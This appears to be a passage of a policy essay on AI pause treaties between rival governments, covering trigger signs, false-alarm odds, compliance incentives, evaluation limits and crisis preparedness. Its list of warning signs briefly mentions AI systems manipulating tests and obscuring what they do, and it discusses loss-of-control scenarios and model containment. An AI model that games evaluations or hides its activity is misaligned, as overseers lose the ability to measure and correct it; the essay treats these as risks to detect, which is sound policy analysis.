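Wagman suggests five indicators: rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual growth in computing power, and practices that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing. Outsiders can estimate computing power from electricity use, but a company may be adding chips because it has more customers. A laboratory that looks harder for attempts to manipulate tests will find more of them, so the pact could penalise the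 most honest testers.

The parties would have to put figures on words such as "rapid" and "unusual" and decide how many of the five signs must appear to meet the threshold. Suppose each sign has a 10 percent chance of appearing in a harmless year and a 60 percent chance if the danger is real, independently of the others.

| Signs required | Chance of a false alarm in a harmless year | Chance of catching a real danger |
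|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 99% |
| Any two | 8% | 91% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 68% |
| All five | 0.001% | 8% |

Two signs seem reasonable on these invented numbers. But extra chips also speed up research, so in practice the signs would often appear together, and the second would add less evidence than the table implies.

If both governments had to agree that the signs were present, either could block the pause. If one could declare it alone, as in the snapback of sanctions on Iran, it might do so falsely to hold the other back. But unlike the countries that restored those sanctions, it would also have to pause its own work. The leader would lose a lot by making a false declaration, while a country that is behind would lose little because it could use the time to catch up by studying what others have published.

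Neither government can force the other to stay paused, but they could agree that a pause lasts for a fixed time and ends early only if both want it to. They should also appoint and fund inspectors before the first pause, because Russia and China managed to leave the Iran sanctions without a monitoring panel.

The governments have to list exactly which work must stop, but they could be vaguer about how they would punish violations. A known threshold would also tempt a company to start its largest training run just before it expected a pause, much as Chinese investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. A pause that also covered runs already under way would remove most of that temptation.

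A dangerous ability could appear without any of the five signs, so the pact would need a way to add new signs quickly. Ending a pause may be harder than starting one, because the pause is meant to last until safeguards catch up and there is no agreed way to measure whether they have.

### Whether rivals would comply

The most common objection to all these treaties, which also applies to national laws, is that someone would cheat. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and Parekh reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If a 60- to 90-day waiting period delayed American research by two months, as Lifland estimates, it would use up a sixth to a third of that lead.

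Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and argues that it isn't necessary. A small example shows why. Suppose these are the values to one country of each combination:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | −20 |
| Race | 5 | −10 |

If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q − 20(1 − q) and racing is worth 5q − 10(1 − q). Holding back is better only if q is above two-thirds, which is more trust than the two countries have. If inspectors would catch cheating early enough for the other side to resume its own work, and this changed the payoff from being cheated from −20 to −12, holding back would be better if q is above 29 percent.

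But this assumes that each country prefers a joint slowdown to winning the race alone. If winning were worth 15 instead of 5, racing would be the better choice at any level of trust, and improving inspections of this kind would not change that. So the disagreement is mainly about how governments see the danger, and less about whether they trust each other. Wagman thinks neither side would gain from losing control of AI. Scher and colleagues agree, but concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to stop.

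### Whether tests would find the capability

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is a serious problem for Barten's treaty and Anthropic's blocking power because both depend on a finding about what a model can do. The 10²⁴ cap avoids the problem by counting operations instead of testing the model, and the waiting period avoids it by requiring only a comparison of general ability, which is easier to measure than danger.

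Scher and colleagues argue that the uncertainty is a reason to stop early. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. Under the rule for setting thresholds, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe justifies acting if a missed catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as a needless halt. For anyone who accepts a 10 percent estimate for human extinction, that condition is easy to meet.

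The 10 percent risk estimate is the weak point of this argument. Experts disagree widely about it, and the calculation should count only the part of the risk that the treaty would prevent. A needless halt of several decades would also do great harm, including deaths from diseases that better AI might have helped to cure. The case for capping training below the level of existing models therefore depends on a high estimate of the risk and strong confidence in enforcement. A waiting period can be justified with a much lower estimate and much less confidence.

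### Preparing for any crisis

Some researchers would put more of the effort into general preparedness, because any list of triggers leaves something out and a government that prepares for one threat may be poorly prepared for another. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of Britain, where pandemic influenza topped the official list of risks from 2008 to 2020. Britain's plans did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as many did with COVID-19.

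In trial ratings, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. The ability to contain a model or cut off its computing power was needed in fewer scenarios, but often decided the outcome in those. Scenarios in which people lose control of AI required up to 12 of the 13 abilities rated, so lacking just one could cause the whole response to fail.

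General capacity would have been useful in June 2026, when officials needed people who could quickly judge how serious the flaw in Fable 5 was. But it can't replace a trigger meant to make a promise believable, because a government that can act may still decide not to.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) suggests a way to combine the two. A public authority would publish crisis scenarios, and each AI company, cloud provider and government agency would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority could then find gaps before a crisis, such as two agencies that each expect the other to shut down a data centre. The proposal addresses a problem seen in climate cooperation experiments, where people who would all prefer to cooperate stop contributing when they don't know where the dangerous threshold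 lies.

To discourage empty promises, companies could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The bond would have to be very large to matter. A company with $10 billion of sales depending on its next model would readily forfeit a $100 million bond, unless breaking the promise also meant losing something it could not buy back, such as permission to release the model.
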